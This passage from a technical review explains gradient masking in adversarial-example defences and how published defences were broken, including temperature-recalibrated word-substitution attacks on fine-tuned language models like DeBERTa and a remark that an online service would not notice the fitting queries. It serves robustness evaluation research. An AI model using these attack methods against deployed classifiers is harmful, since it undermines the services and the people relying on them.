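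However, removing a masking layer is not always enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also examines a defence whose largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant, as Carlini and Wagner had done with distilled networks, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%. A loss designed for that defence then lowered it to under 0.5%. The repaired attack on a squeezed model might similarly need tuning to reach full strength.

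Kanai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a scaled tanh before the softmax and no temperature, then attacked them with 100 steps of untargeted PGD at a budget of 4/255. The networks with large values before the tanh were vulnerable, even though the tanh kept the softmax's inputs small. This suggests that training with a tanh at the output does not by itself move the decision boundary beyond the attack's budget.

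Their own alternative shows why evaluations should not rely on gradient-free attacks alone. It replaces the tanh with a function that peaks at an input of about 2.4 and then falls slightly, so the best logits are finite. A CIFAR-10 network with this function and ordinary training kept 31.7% accuracy under Square Attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.3% without the function. It kept 23.4% under an attack that estimates gradients from the outputs, but 0.0% under a strong targeted white-box attack based on logit differences.

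Nobody seems to have published an attack on squeezed models. *TENET* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2023), by the same three researchers, returns to defensive distillation and combines it with measures of the network's uncertainty, but it does not cite the squeezed models. The conclusion that an attack on the logits would succeed therefore comes from algebra and has not been tested. The algebra does not determine how far the images lie from a squeezed model's decision boundary, so finding out would require running the attack.

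## Discontinuous and quantised activations

A saturated unit leaves the attacker with a gradient too small to use, whereas an activation that jumps causes what Athalye and colleagues class as a shattered gradient. This gradient may have an ordinary size, but it only describes the function up to the next jump, and the attacker's first step may cross that jump. Lowering the gain or dividing the logits by a temperature gives the attacker no information about the function beyond it.

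### Keeping only the largest outputs

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient on purpose. They replaced every ReLU with the k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA), which compares all the outputs $y$ of a layer, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

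Layers differ in size, so $k$ is set for each layer as a fixed sparsity ratio $\gamma$ times the number of outputs, rounded down. With $\gamma = 0.1$, about a tenth of each layer's outputs stay active.

A layer of five units with $k=2$ can show the effect. One pixel has value $x$, which starts at 0. Unit 2 outputs $2.01 + x$, unit 3 outputs $2.00 + 3x$, and the other outputs don't depend on $x$. The gap between the correct logit and the wrong one is a weighted sum of the outputs the layer keeps.

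| Unit | Weight | Output at $x=0$ | After k-WTA | Output at $x=0.01$ | After k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Gap | | | 7.02 | | −1.06 |

At $x=0$ the gap is $7.02 + 2x$, with a slope of 2, so an attacker who wants to shrink the gap lowers the pixel. With a budget of 0.01, this reduces the gap to 7.00. The slope at $x=0$ does not depend on unit 3, which has a negative weight and overtakes unit 2 at $x = 0.005$. Because of unit 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 would have fooled the classifier.

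With a ReLU and the same weights, the gap would be $3.52 - 4x$. The slope would correctly show that increasing $x$ lowers the gap, and a change of 0.01 in $x$ would change the gap by only 0.04. So in this example the jump creates the adversarial example and also hides it from gradient-based attacks.

### The case for dense jumps

Xiao and colleagues argue that such jumps surround every input. Their theorem covers a single layer with random initial weights, $m$ inputs and $l$ units. Multiplying the input by a positive constant doesn't change which units win, so they measure only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the input. If the squared length of that part is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the input's squared length, the set of winners changes with very high probability, provided that the layer is wide enough:

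$$l \geq C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. A wider layer therefore changes its winners after a smaller perturbation. The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, and a new set of winners doesn't always mean a new prediction.

A second theorem is meant to explain why tiny changes to the weights don't ruin training, even though tiny changes to the pixels scramble the network's activations. In a sufficiently wide random layer, different training images activate completely separate sets of units, so the network can fit each image almost independently. In practice the sets overlap, but each weight update changes the active units for only a few images, so the loss summed over all images stays fairly smooth. The networks trained normally, although for $\gamma$ below 0.2 Xiao and colleagues had to start from a higher ratio and lower it gradually. These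 networks are another counterexample to Katzir and Elovici's claim that a network without useful attack gradients cannot learn.

On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), k-WTA networks had higher robust accuracy than ReLU networks under every training method tested. The gain was 13.1 percentage points with ordinary training and 7.1 with adversarial training. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, an ordinarily trained k-WTA network had 62.2% robust accuracy, while its ReLU counterpart had 0.0%.

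Xiao and colleagues looked for masking with transfer attacks, including examples made on a second copy of the same network trained from a different starting point. These did less damage than the white-box attacks. An ordinarily trained k-WTA network kept 71.2% accuracy on examples from the second copy, compared with 13.1% under the best white-box attack. They took this as a sign that the white-box result was the true worst case.

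Their own figures gave some reason for doubt. Four white-box attacks each reduced the ordinary ReLU network to 1.5% accuracy or less, while the same attacks left the k-WTA network with accuracies ranging from 13.1% to 55.6%.

### Averaging over nearby points

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports an attack on the released k-WTA networks with $\gamma = 0.1$. It first criticizes the transfer test because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. Transfer attacks therefore typically succeed less than half the time and can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. The original white-box attacks also ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

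Running PGD for 400 steps did not fix the problem. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot along a random direction showed that the logit gap stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there, and jumped again, all within a change of 0.1% of the input. PGD failed to raise the loss steadily because it was following the slope of one tiny plateau after another.

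The successful attack sampled a much larger neighbourhood. At each of 100 steps, it drew 20,000 random perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget, and averaged the gradient information over them. In total, it used two million perturbed copies of each image. Needing this much computation to break the defence doesn't make it robust, because robust accuracy measures whether an attack succeeds, not how long it takes.

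| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | Strongest original attack | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

It is not entirely clear what the attack averaged. The text proposes estimating the gradient from finite differences, which compare the loss at separate points, but the printed formula averages the gradients at those points. These quantities differ when the function has jumps. In the five-unit example, the average slope over points evenly spread between $x = -0.05$ and $x = 0.05$ is −1.6, because 55% of the points have a slope of 2 and the rest a slope of −6. The finite difference between the two ends is about −82, because it includes the jump. Both have the right sign here, but only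 the finite difference is guaranteed to include a jump.

With adversarial training, k-WTA did worse than the ReLU it replaced. Xiao and colleagues generated the training examples with eight steps of PGD, which k-WTA's discontinuities made unreliable, so the network mostly learned to resist an attack that was already failing.

The result also contradicts the assumption that white-box gradient attacks are always at least as strong as black-box ones. Rounding the logits of an undefended network very finely makes every gradient zero or undefined, but it barely affects an attacker who only compares outputs. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that k-WTA would have been the first defence whose gradient masking stopped both kinds of attack, and that Xiao and colleagues had not tested an attacker who can query the network and has its training data.

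### A smooth substitute in the backward pass

Averaging treats the network as a box to be sampled. If the attacker knows which layer is causing the trouble, there is usually a cheaper method, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes each layer's output, and the backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together. BPDA changes only the second:

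1. Find a differentiable function $g$ that roughly matches the troublesome layer $f^i$.
2. Run the forward pass through the real network, including $f^i$.
3. In the backward pass, use the derivative of $g$ wherever the derivative of $f^i$ should appear.
4. Take an ordinary attack step, and repeat.

The simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. It suits a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, since the cleaned image resembles the original. Researchers had already used this substitution, called the "straight-through estimator", to train networks with quantised units.

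The true derivative of $\text{sign}(h)$ is zero everywhere except at the jump. Suppose $h = 0.3$ and the unit's output enters the logit gap with a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. With a substitute derivative of 1, the attacker gets a slope of 2 with respect to $h$ and pushes $h$ down. The contribution stays at 2 until $h$ crosses zero, then drops to −2. The substitute slope therefore gives the correct direction of the change, though not its size.

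Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes, instead of keeping the real layer in the forward pass, made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. The later layers then receive values that the real network never produces, so their derivatives are those of a different computation. Keeping the real layer is not always necessary, since Brendel and Bethge's reduced-gain copy changed both passes and still worked. BPDA's gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps.

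Xiao and colleagues predicted that BPDA would fail against k-WTA, because they knew of no smooth approximation to k-WTA and thought that any approximation would accumulate errors from layer to layer. The averaging attack does not use BPDA, so it did not test this prediction, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves finding a smooth substitute as an exercise.

### Binarised networks

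Quantised networks save memory and power by using few distinct values for their weights, activations or both. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) defines the extreme case, in which every weight is −1 or +1 and the activation is the sign function. These networks appeared to resist adversarial attacks, although they were not designed as a defence.

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) trained MNIST networks with a full-precision first layer and binarised hidden layers, using the straight-through estimator for gradients. They also trained a version with a small learned number that scales down the hidden activations. The table gives the accuracy of their largest networks under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, first with gradients from the network itself and then with examples made on a substitute model.

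| Network | White-box FGSM | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarised | 78% | 39% |
| Binarised and scaled | 16% | 54% |

Attacks on the plain binarised network work much better when they don't use the network's own gradients, which is a strong sign of masking. The scaling factor removes all of the plain network's advantage against white-box attacks, even though the hidden activations are still discontinuous. Galloway and colleagues traced the effect to the logits, which in a smaller network were about four times as large without the scaling. They compared it to defensive distillation, in which oversized logits saturate the softmax.

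Galloway and colleagues also suspected that the discontinuities themselves cause a second kind of masking, because the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced most full-precision networks to zero accuracy but still left a binarised one at 19% after 1,000 steps. Accuracy stayed higher when some of the binary weights were redrawn at random on every forward pass, at 71% after 100 steps and 38% after 1,000. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so any accuracy above zero suggests that the search got stuck. An attacker facing random weights should average the gradient over many draws before each step, a standard technique called expectation over transformation. Galloway and colleagues did not report such a test, so the 38% is weak evidence of robustness.

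Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, repeated the investigation on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. A full-precision VGG-16, a standard image classifier, kept 0.00% accuracy after 20 random restarts, while a version with binary weights and activations kept 59.26%. A binarised ResNet-18 kept only 1.94%. Robustness that depends so heavily on the architecture is unlikely to come from binarisation. More steps did not help the attack, and adversarial examples from a full-precision network were more effective than white-box ones. Raising the budget did help, so that check did not reveal the masking.

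Gupta and Ajanthan's repair rescales the logits before computing the gradient, as Carlini and Wagner had done with distilled networks. Here there is no training temperature to divide by, so they give two methods for choosing the multiplier $\beta$. The first measures how strongly the logits respond to the pixels by taking the average singular value of the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, and sets $\beta$ to the inverse of that value. It then adjusts $\beta$ where necessary to keep the true class's probability a minimum distance below 1. The second picks the $\beta$ at which the gradient is most sensitive to the input.

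Gupta and Ajanthan report near-perfect attack success with this repair, both on networks with binary weights and on networks with binary activations. Sign-based attacks ignore the gradient's size, so the repair must improve them by changing the softmax probabilities. Once the straight-through estimator supplies a gradient across the jumps, a saturated softmax seems to cause most of the remaining gradient masking.

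Combining quantised networks did not help either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* evaluates EMPIR, a majority vote between a full-precision network and two with 2-bit activations. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1. Their code already contained a BPDA-style gradient, and 100 steps of PGD on the three networks' averaged probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031.

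### Spiking networks and the choice of surrogate

Most current work on this problem concerns spiking neural networks, which imitate nerve cells and can run on very low-power chips. Each unit adds up its input over several time steps in a "membrane potential", part of which leaks away at every step. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the unit fires and outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

The derivative of this step is zero except at the threshold, so training replaces it with a surrogate gradient, much as BPDA does for an attacker. One common choice is a triangle. If $u$ is the potential minus the threshold, the surrogate is

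$$h(u) = \frac{1}{w^2}\max(w - |u|,\, 0),$$

where $w$ sets the width. For a unit at $u = 1.2$, a surrogate with $w = 1$ gives 0, while one with $w = 2$ gives 0.2. The network is the same in both cases, but the first attacker can't tell that the unit matters.

Attackers have usually reused the surrogate gradient from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security. It tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds, and reports that this makes attacks significantly more effective. It also uses Square Attack, which needs no gradient. This evaluation is a much better test than a single surrogate, though all the surrogates could miss the same large jump.

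*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) deals with jumps more directly, for binary inputs. Its attack uses the surrogate gradient only to shortlist input values. It then flips each one, measures the change in the network's output, and keeps the flips that help the attack. The measurement corrects the surrogate when it is misleading about a particular value.

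The gradient can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the spikes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studies networks trained with error signals sent back through random matrices. Attacks that used these signals as gradients were often ineffective, and the paper treats this as a new source of obfuscation outside the three standard ones. But an attacker has no reason to use the training signals. The paper's attack computes gradients with ordinary surrogates on a separate model, so the trained network is unchanged.

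Some recent work still treats a small surrogate gradient as robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that an undefended spiking architecture, SEW-ResNet, resists attacks about as well as several published defences, and attributes this to its sparse input gradients. The paper checks the size of the gradients to rule out masking, but this is not enough. The k-WTA networks also had gradients, but they were useless to an attacker because they changed completely a short distance away. In a spiking network, part of the sparsity also comes from the surrogate, which an attacker can replace.

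Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, go further and train the network to make its surrogate gradient small. They model the potentials in a layer as normally distributed around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, both measured from the threshold, and penalise the share that falls inside the triangle:

$$\Omega = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu + w}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - w}{\sigma}\right),$$

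where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This closely resembles the saturation penalty for hidden units, and the network can satisfy it in the same unhelpful way, by scaling everything up. With $\mu = 0$ and $w = 1$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 10 cuts the share from 68% to 8%, but it need not make any unit harder to flip.

On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, their network kept 47.59% accuracy under FGSM, 20.55% under PGD and 16.85% under BIM. The best earlier method kept 8.55% under PGD. The iterative attacks do more damage than FGSM, as expected, but all three follow a gradient that the defence was trained to shrink. The theory behind the method bounds the change in the loss by a gradient term plus a remainder, and the penalty reduces only the gradient term. In a network of step functions, the jumps appear in the remainder. An attack with several wider surrogates, followed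 by one without gradients, would show how much of the gain is real robustness.

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked spiking object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects in a photograph. At a budget of 8/255, ten steps of PGD cut the accuracy score of one detector, EMS-YOLO, from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector still reported 71% as many objects as before. A stronger attack with 100 adaptive steps removed 89% of the detections but left a slightly higher score of 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that this reversal is not a masking effect, because examples from other models did not transfer, a separate attack on the membrane potentials worked only on this detector, and more PGD steps removed more detections.

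They are right that the gradients carry information, since the detector lost about nine-tenths of its accuracy either way. The reversal has a simpler explanation. Their attack minimises the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy, so a better optimiser should remove more boxes but need not lower accuracy further. By that standard, ten-step PGD worked badly, removing 75% of the detections at a budget of 2/255 but only 29% at 8/255, although a larger budget should not weaken an attack. The step size grew with the budget, so the larger steps may have overshot the region where the surrogate gradient was reliable. Starting the attack at 8/255 from the perturbations found at 2/255 would test this.

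## Miscalibrated confidence as a source of apparent robustness

Gradient masking can arise without a defence, because ordinary training can leave a classifier so confident that its softmax saturates like that of a distilled network. Such a classifier is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often it is right. For example, it might report 99.9% confidence on every input but classify only 89% of them correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs does not show that an attacker will struggle to get a useful signal from it.

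### Zero loss in ordinary image classifiers

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* measured the effect in networks with no defence. Its main example is a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, trained without weight decay or anything else to keep the weights small. FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 left it with 14.04% accuracy.

The average gap between the network's two largest logits was 7.20 on images where FGSM succeeded and 18.73 on images where it failed. The gradient was also about 60 times smaller where the attack failed. Once the gap reaches about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the right class to 1, so many of the failures probably come from rounding.

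The simplest repair is to divide the logits by a constant $T$ before computing the loss, as Carlini and Wagner had done with distilled networks. With $T=10$, FGSM reduced accuracy to 3.51%, compared with 14.04% without the division. Larger constants worked slightly less well, giving 4.40% at $T=50$ and 4.51% at $T=100$. This makes sense because dividing a logit gap of 18.73 by 100 leaves 0.19, so the softmax gives all ten classes nearly the same probability and the gradient pushes the image towards nine wrong classes at once. At $T=10$ the gap is 1.9, and the second most likely class still gets more weight than the other wrong classes. Targeting that class directly avoids the problem and gave the lowest accuracy, 3.08%.

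PGD had less room to improve because it already reduced accuracy to 0.24% at this budget. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, dividing by 10 lowered accuracy under PGD from 3.82% to 0.11%.

Errors of this size can mislead people who compare models, because some models saturate more than others. Under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared to be 10.14 percentage points more robust. The difference shrank to 0.41 points once the attack avoided zero loss and used smooth substitutes for the ReLU and max pooling in the backward pass. Removing most of the weights from a large unregularised network seemed to lower its accuracy under attack by more than 25 points, but the real loss was below one point. The large network had looked more robust because it was more saturated. By contrast, the full set of repairs to the attack lowered an adversarially trained network's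 accuracy under PGD only from 65.58% to 64.82% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

### Text attacks that read probabilities

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in text classifiers. The main model was DeBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to label film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. The paper used four standard attacks with default settings. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. Because text can't be shifted by small amounts as pixels can, the attacks limit a measure of how far the new text departs from the original.

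Attacks of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. Rank the words by how much the model's probability for the right class depends on each of them.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, try several replacements, and keep the one that lowers that probability most.
3. Move on to the next word, and stop when the predicted class changes or no words are left.

The search compares probabilities and needs no gradient, but it still fails when the probabilities saturate. Suppose the gap between a model's two logits for a review is 5. Removing "superb" lowers the gap to 2 and the probability of the right class from 0.993 to 0.881. Removing "film" lowers the gap only to 4.9 and leaves the probability at about 0.993, so the attack starts with "superb". If the logits are 100 times as large, the gaps are 500, 200 and 490. The computer stores all three probabilities as exactly 1, so the search ranks "superb" no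 higher than "film".

Raina and colleagues deliberately created this situation by changing only the test temperature. Dividing the logits by a temperature far below 1 produced an overconfident copy of the model, and a temperature far above 1 produced an underconfident one. Average confidence on unaltered reviews was 97.08% for the original, 99.98% for the overconfident copy and 50.00007% for the underconfident copy. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so only about a dozen values lie between 50% and the underconfident copy's average, and many words must tie.

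Comparing the word rankings from the original model with those from the overconfident copy shows how far the search is misdirected. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The table gives accuracy under each attack. "Recalibrated" means the attacker corrected the temperature on a private copy of the model, built the adversarial examples there, and tested them on the unmodified model.

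| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident copy | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident copy, recalibrated | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident copy | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Trained with gradient normalisation | 33.71% | 47.22% | 53.03% | 59.10% |
| The same, recalibrated | 32.40% | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |

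All three versions of the ordinary model agree on every review, so each has 88.96% accuracy on unaltered text. The overconfident copy's apparent gain in robustness must therefore be masking, and recalibration removes nearly all of it. BAE was the weakest attack on the ordinary model and the one overconfidence disrupted least.

The effect also appeared in other models and datasets. On Rotten Tomatoes, overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.01% to 53.63% for RoBERTa and from 21.01% to 45.84% for BERT. DeBERTa's accuracy on AGNews, a four-class set of news articles, rose from 31.63% to 84.79%. On Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, the rise was smaller, from 5.77% to 16.62%.

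### Overconfidence from gradient normalisation

Raina and colleagues first noticed the problem in Danskin's descent direction, a method that aimed at real robustness. This form of adversarial training combines the gradients from several adversarial examples into one weight update. A DeBERTa model trained with their text version had 99.97% average confidence and kept 66.73% accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack. After recalibration, its accuracy under the same attack was 22.89%.

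They traced the overconfidence to a step in the implementation that rescales the whole weight gradient to the same length at every update. Replacing this step with gradient clipping, which shortens only unusually long gradients, brought average confidence back to 97.16%. Adding the rescaling step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised confidence to 99.96%.

A likely reason is that normalisation makes every batch of training examples count equally. Without it, a batch that the model already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient and barely changes the model's weights. With normalisation, that batch contributes as much as a batch full of mistakes, and the easiest way to lower its loss further is to push the logits apart.

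Other forms of adversarial training also became overconfident when Raina and colleagues added normalisation. Without normalisation, recalibration barely changed their accuracy, so their smaller gains over the ordinary model did not come from a badly scaled softmax. Danskin's method improved when each training example came from a longer search. With five examples per text and seven search steps, instead of three of each, its accuracy under PWWS was 31.68% before recalibration and 29.92% after it, compared with 20.42% for the ordinary model. This version therefore seems to have gained some real robustness.

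### Choosing the attacker's temperature

Raina and colleagues describe two ways to choose the temperature for the private copy. The quicker one is ordinary calibration. The attacker takes labelled, unaltered texts $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$ and finds the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(x_i; T).$$

This requires the logits, or at least the gaps between them. An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover the gaps by taking logarithms, if no probability has rounded to zero. If the model is behind an online service, the fitting itself would not look suspicious, because it needs only predictions for ordinary texts.

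The slower method searches directly for the temperature that minimises accuracy under attack. Raina and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on a validation set at each temperature they tried, and used a standard one-dimensional search to choose the next. This works because accuracy under attack is high at both extremes of confidence and low in between. The slower method takes many more queries, often with very similar texts, which an online service might notice and block.

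Ordinary calibration was enough for the overconfident models but failed on the underconfident copy. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 31.52% after calibration, almost the same as before, while the temperature search lowered it to 21.98%. Raina and colleagues suggest that calibration works poorly here because the right temperature must be in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

A simpler explanation is that the gradient also vanished in the temperature fit. A confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.000003, and at that gap the calibration loss changes by only about 0.0000014 per unit of temperature. At the learning rate used, 0.01, 5,000 steps of plain gradient descent would move the temperature from 1 to about 0.9999, but it needs to fall by several orders of magnitude. Average confidence after the fit was 50.00004%, so the fit had made almost no useful change to the temperature.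 Trying a few widely spaced temperatures would avoid the problem.

Flexible calibration methods can further inflate apparent robustness. Raina and colleagues tried a multi-class version of Platt scaling, which fits more parameters than temperature scaling, and accuracy under attack on the underconfident copy rose above 70%. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change the order of the logits, so examples that fool the recalibrated copy may not fool the original.

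### Why transferred examples missed most of it

An attacker could also leave the confidence alone, build adversarial examples on an ordinary model and try them on the overconfident one. Raina and colleagues did this with the model from Danskin's method as the target:

| Attack on the Danskin model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.18% | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% |
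| Examples from the ordinary model | 48.91% | 52.47% | 50.00% | 48.53% |
| Direct, recalibrated | 31.80% | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% |

For every attack except BAE, one of the four, transferred examples lowered accuracy more than direct ones, which is a sign of masking. But they still left accuracy near 50%, far above the true value.

These attacks stop as soon as the source model's prediction changes, so their examples lie only just past that model's decision boundary. A separately trained model has a slightly different boundary and will often still classify them correctly, which probably explains the shortfall. Carlini and Wagner had to require a larger margin before their examples transferred reliably to distilled networks. If the target were the ordinary model with a different temperature, every example would transfer, because the two boundaries are the same.

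### Training text classifiers at a temperature of 200

Raina and colleagues also trained DeBERTa at a high temperature, dividing the logits by 200, and report that some of the resulting robustness is real. Unlike defensive distillation, this involves no teacher or soft labels. The models in the table all used gradient normalisation, because without it the high temperature reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews to 85.12%.

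| Training temperature | Unaltered | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recalibrated | 88.56% | 32.40% | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |
| 200, not recalibrated | 87.55% | 38.87% | 56.62% | 61.01% | 67.20% |
| 200, recalibrated | 87.55% | 35.83% | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.18% |

Without recalibration, the temperature seems to add 46 points of accuracy under DeepWordBug. Recalibration removes 32 of them and leaves 14.

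Their explanation for the remaining gain is that a high training temperature pushes the logits further apart, so an attack has to change them more to flip the prediction. The logits do spread out, but this can't explain the gain, because the effect of each changed word on the logits can grow by the same factor. If the gain is real, it must come from some other difference in what the network learned.

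Several results suggest a real difference. Training at a temperature of 100 raised accuracy under TextFooler by about six points for both BERT and RoBERTa after recalibration. The high temperature also helped adversarially trained models, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 15.13% to 27.36% for one method, ASCC. Longer training was not a substitute, since doubling the number of epochs at a temperature of 1 gave only 23.45% accuracy under DeepWordBug.

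However, the attack may still have been too weak. Raina and colleagues recalibrated these models by fitting the temperature to unaltered texts and did not report results from the stronger method, which searches for the temperature that minimises accuracy under attack. Using one temperature for the whole dataset can also leave the softmax saturated on individual texts. Results under DeepWordBug also varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.71 points, compared with 0.66 for the model trained at a temperature of 1. This could mean that the decision boundary moved by different amounts or that recalibration worked better on some runs than on others.

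They also tested the high-temperature model on adversarial examples from the ordinary model. It kept 46% to 50% accuracy, and they conclude that transfer cannot undo the gain. But the Danskin model kept 49% to 52% in the same kind of test, even though its accuracy under recalibrated attacks was as low as 18%. Because the transfer test missed so much masking in that model, it is weak evidence about whether any remains in the high-temperature model.

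Results on the other datasets make it less likely that a higher training temperature helps in general. On the full AGNews dataset, raising the temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under all four attacks, from 29.46% to 23.50% under TextFooler and from 39.08% to 34.58% under DeepWordBug. But when Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 96,000 training articles, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under each attack, by six points under TextFooler, and they have no explanation for the reversal.

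The amount of training data cannot fully explain the results either. On a paraphrase dataset with only 3,670 training pairs, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 38.83% to 43.92% at a temperature of 10 but fell to 31.88% at 50. On a question-answering dataset with 105,000 examples, accuracy dipped slightly at 10 and was a few points above its starting value at 100.

Carlini and Wagner's negative result is stronger evidence within its setting, distilled digit classifiers, because their attack bypasses the softmax, whereas Raina and colleagues counted the failures of greedy searches that still use probabilities. The gain on Rotten Tomatoes probably includes some real robustness, but measuring how much would require an attack that uses logit differences or only predicted labels.

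All these experiments used encoder models, which read a whole text and assign it a class. Raina and colleagues leave generative language models for future work.

### High training temperatures on images

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) tried the same change on image classifiers but did not recalibrate them. They trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then ran every attack at a test temperature of 1 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, under 20-step PGD, and under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

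| Training temperature | Unaltered | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues present the PGD results as a surprising benefit of high temperatures. They argue that attacking at temperature 1 keeps the gradients from shrinking, so the results reflect the model's true sensitivity. But in these networks, removing the temperature shrinks the gradients by saturating the softmax, as it does in defensive distillation.

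The jump in accuracy from 0.56% at a training temperature of 10 to 91.09% at 30 fits this explanation closely. If an ordinary logit gap is about 5, it grows to 50 at a temperature of 10 and to 150 at 30. 32-bit arithmetic loses the whole gradient when the gap exceeds about 103, which happens only at the higher temperature. A real increase in the distance to the decision boundary would be unlikely to produce such an abrupt change.

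PGD was stronger than the Carlini–Wagner attack on the ordinary network, but on the network trained at a temperature of 50 it left accuracy 57 points higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack did. Even the 36.13% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is a doubtful measure of robustness, because the same version of that attack left 19.19% accuracy on a network that PGD fooled completely. PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would be a better test.

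Their analysis of training does suggest how temperature could change the network itself. At a low temperature, the softmax concentrates on the most likely wrong class, and updates mostly push the image's internal features away from that class. At a high temperature, the wrong classes get similar weights, and so do easy and difficult training examples. This difference can last only until the logits grow enough to cancel the temperature, but it may still affect which features the network learns early on. Raina and colleagues' film reviews have only one wrong class, so there only the weighting of examples could matter.

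### Label smoothing

Training can also make logits unusually small. Label smoothing replaces the usual target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest with

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets the amount of smoothing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the resulting loss in terms of $M_i$, the gap between the right class's logit and that of wrong class $i$:

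$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i M_i + \log\left(1 + \sum_i e^{-M_i}\right).$$

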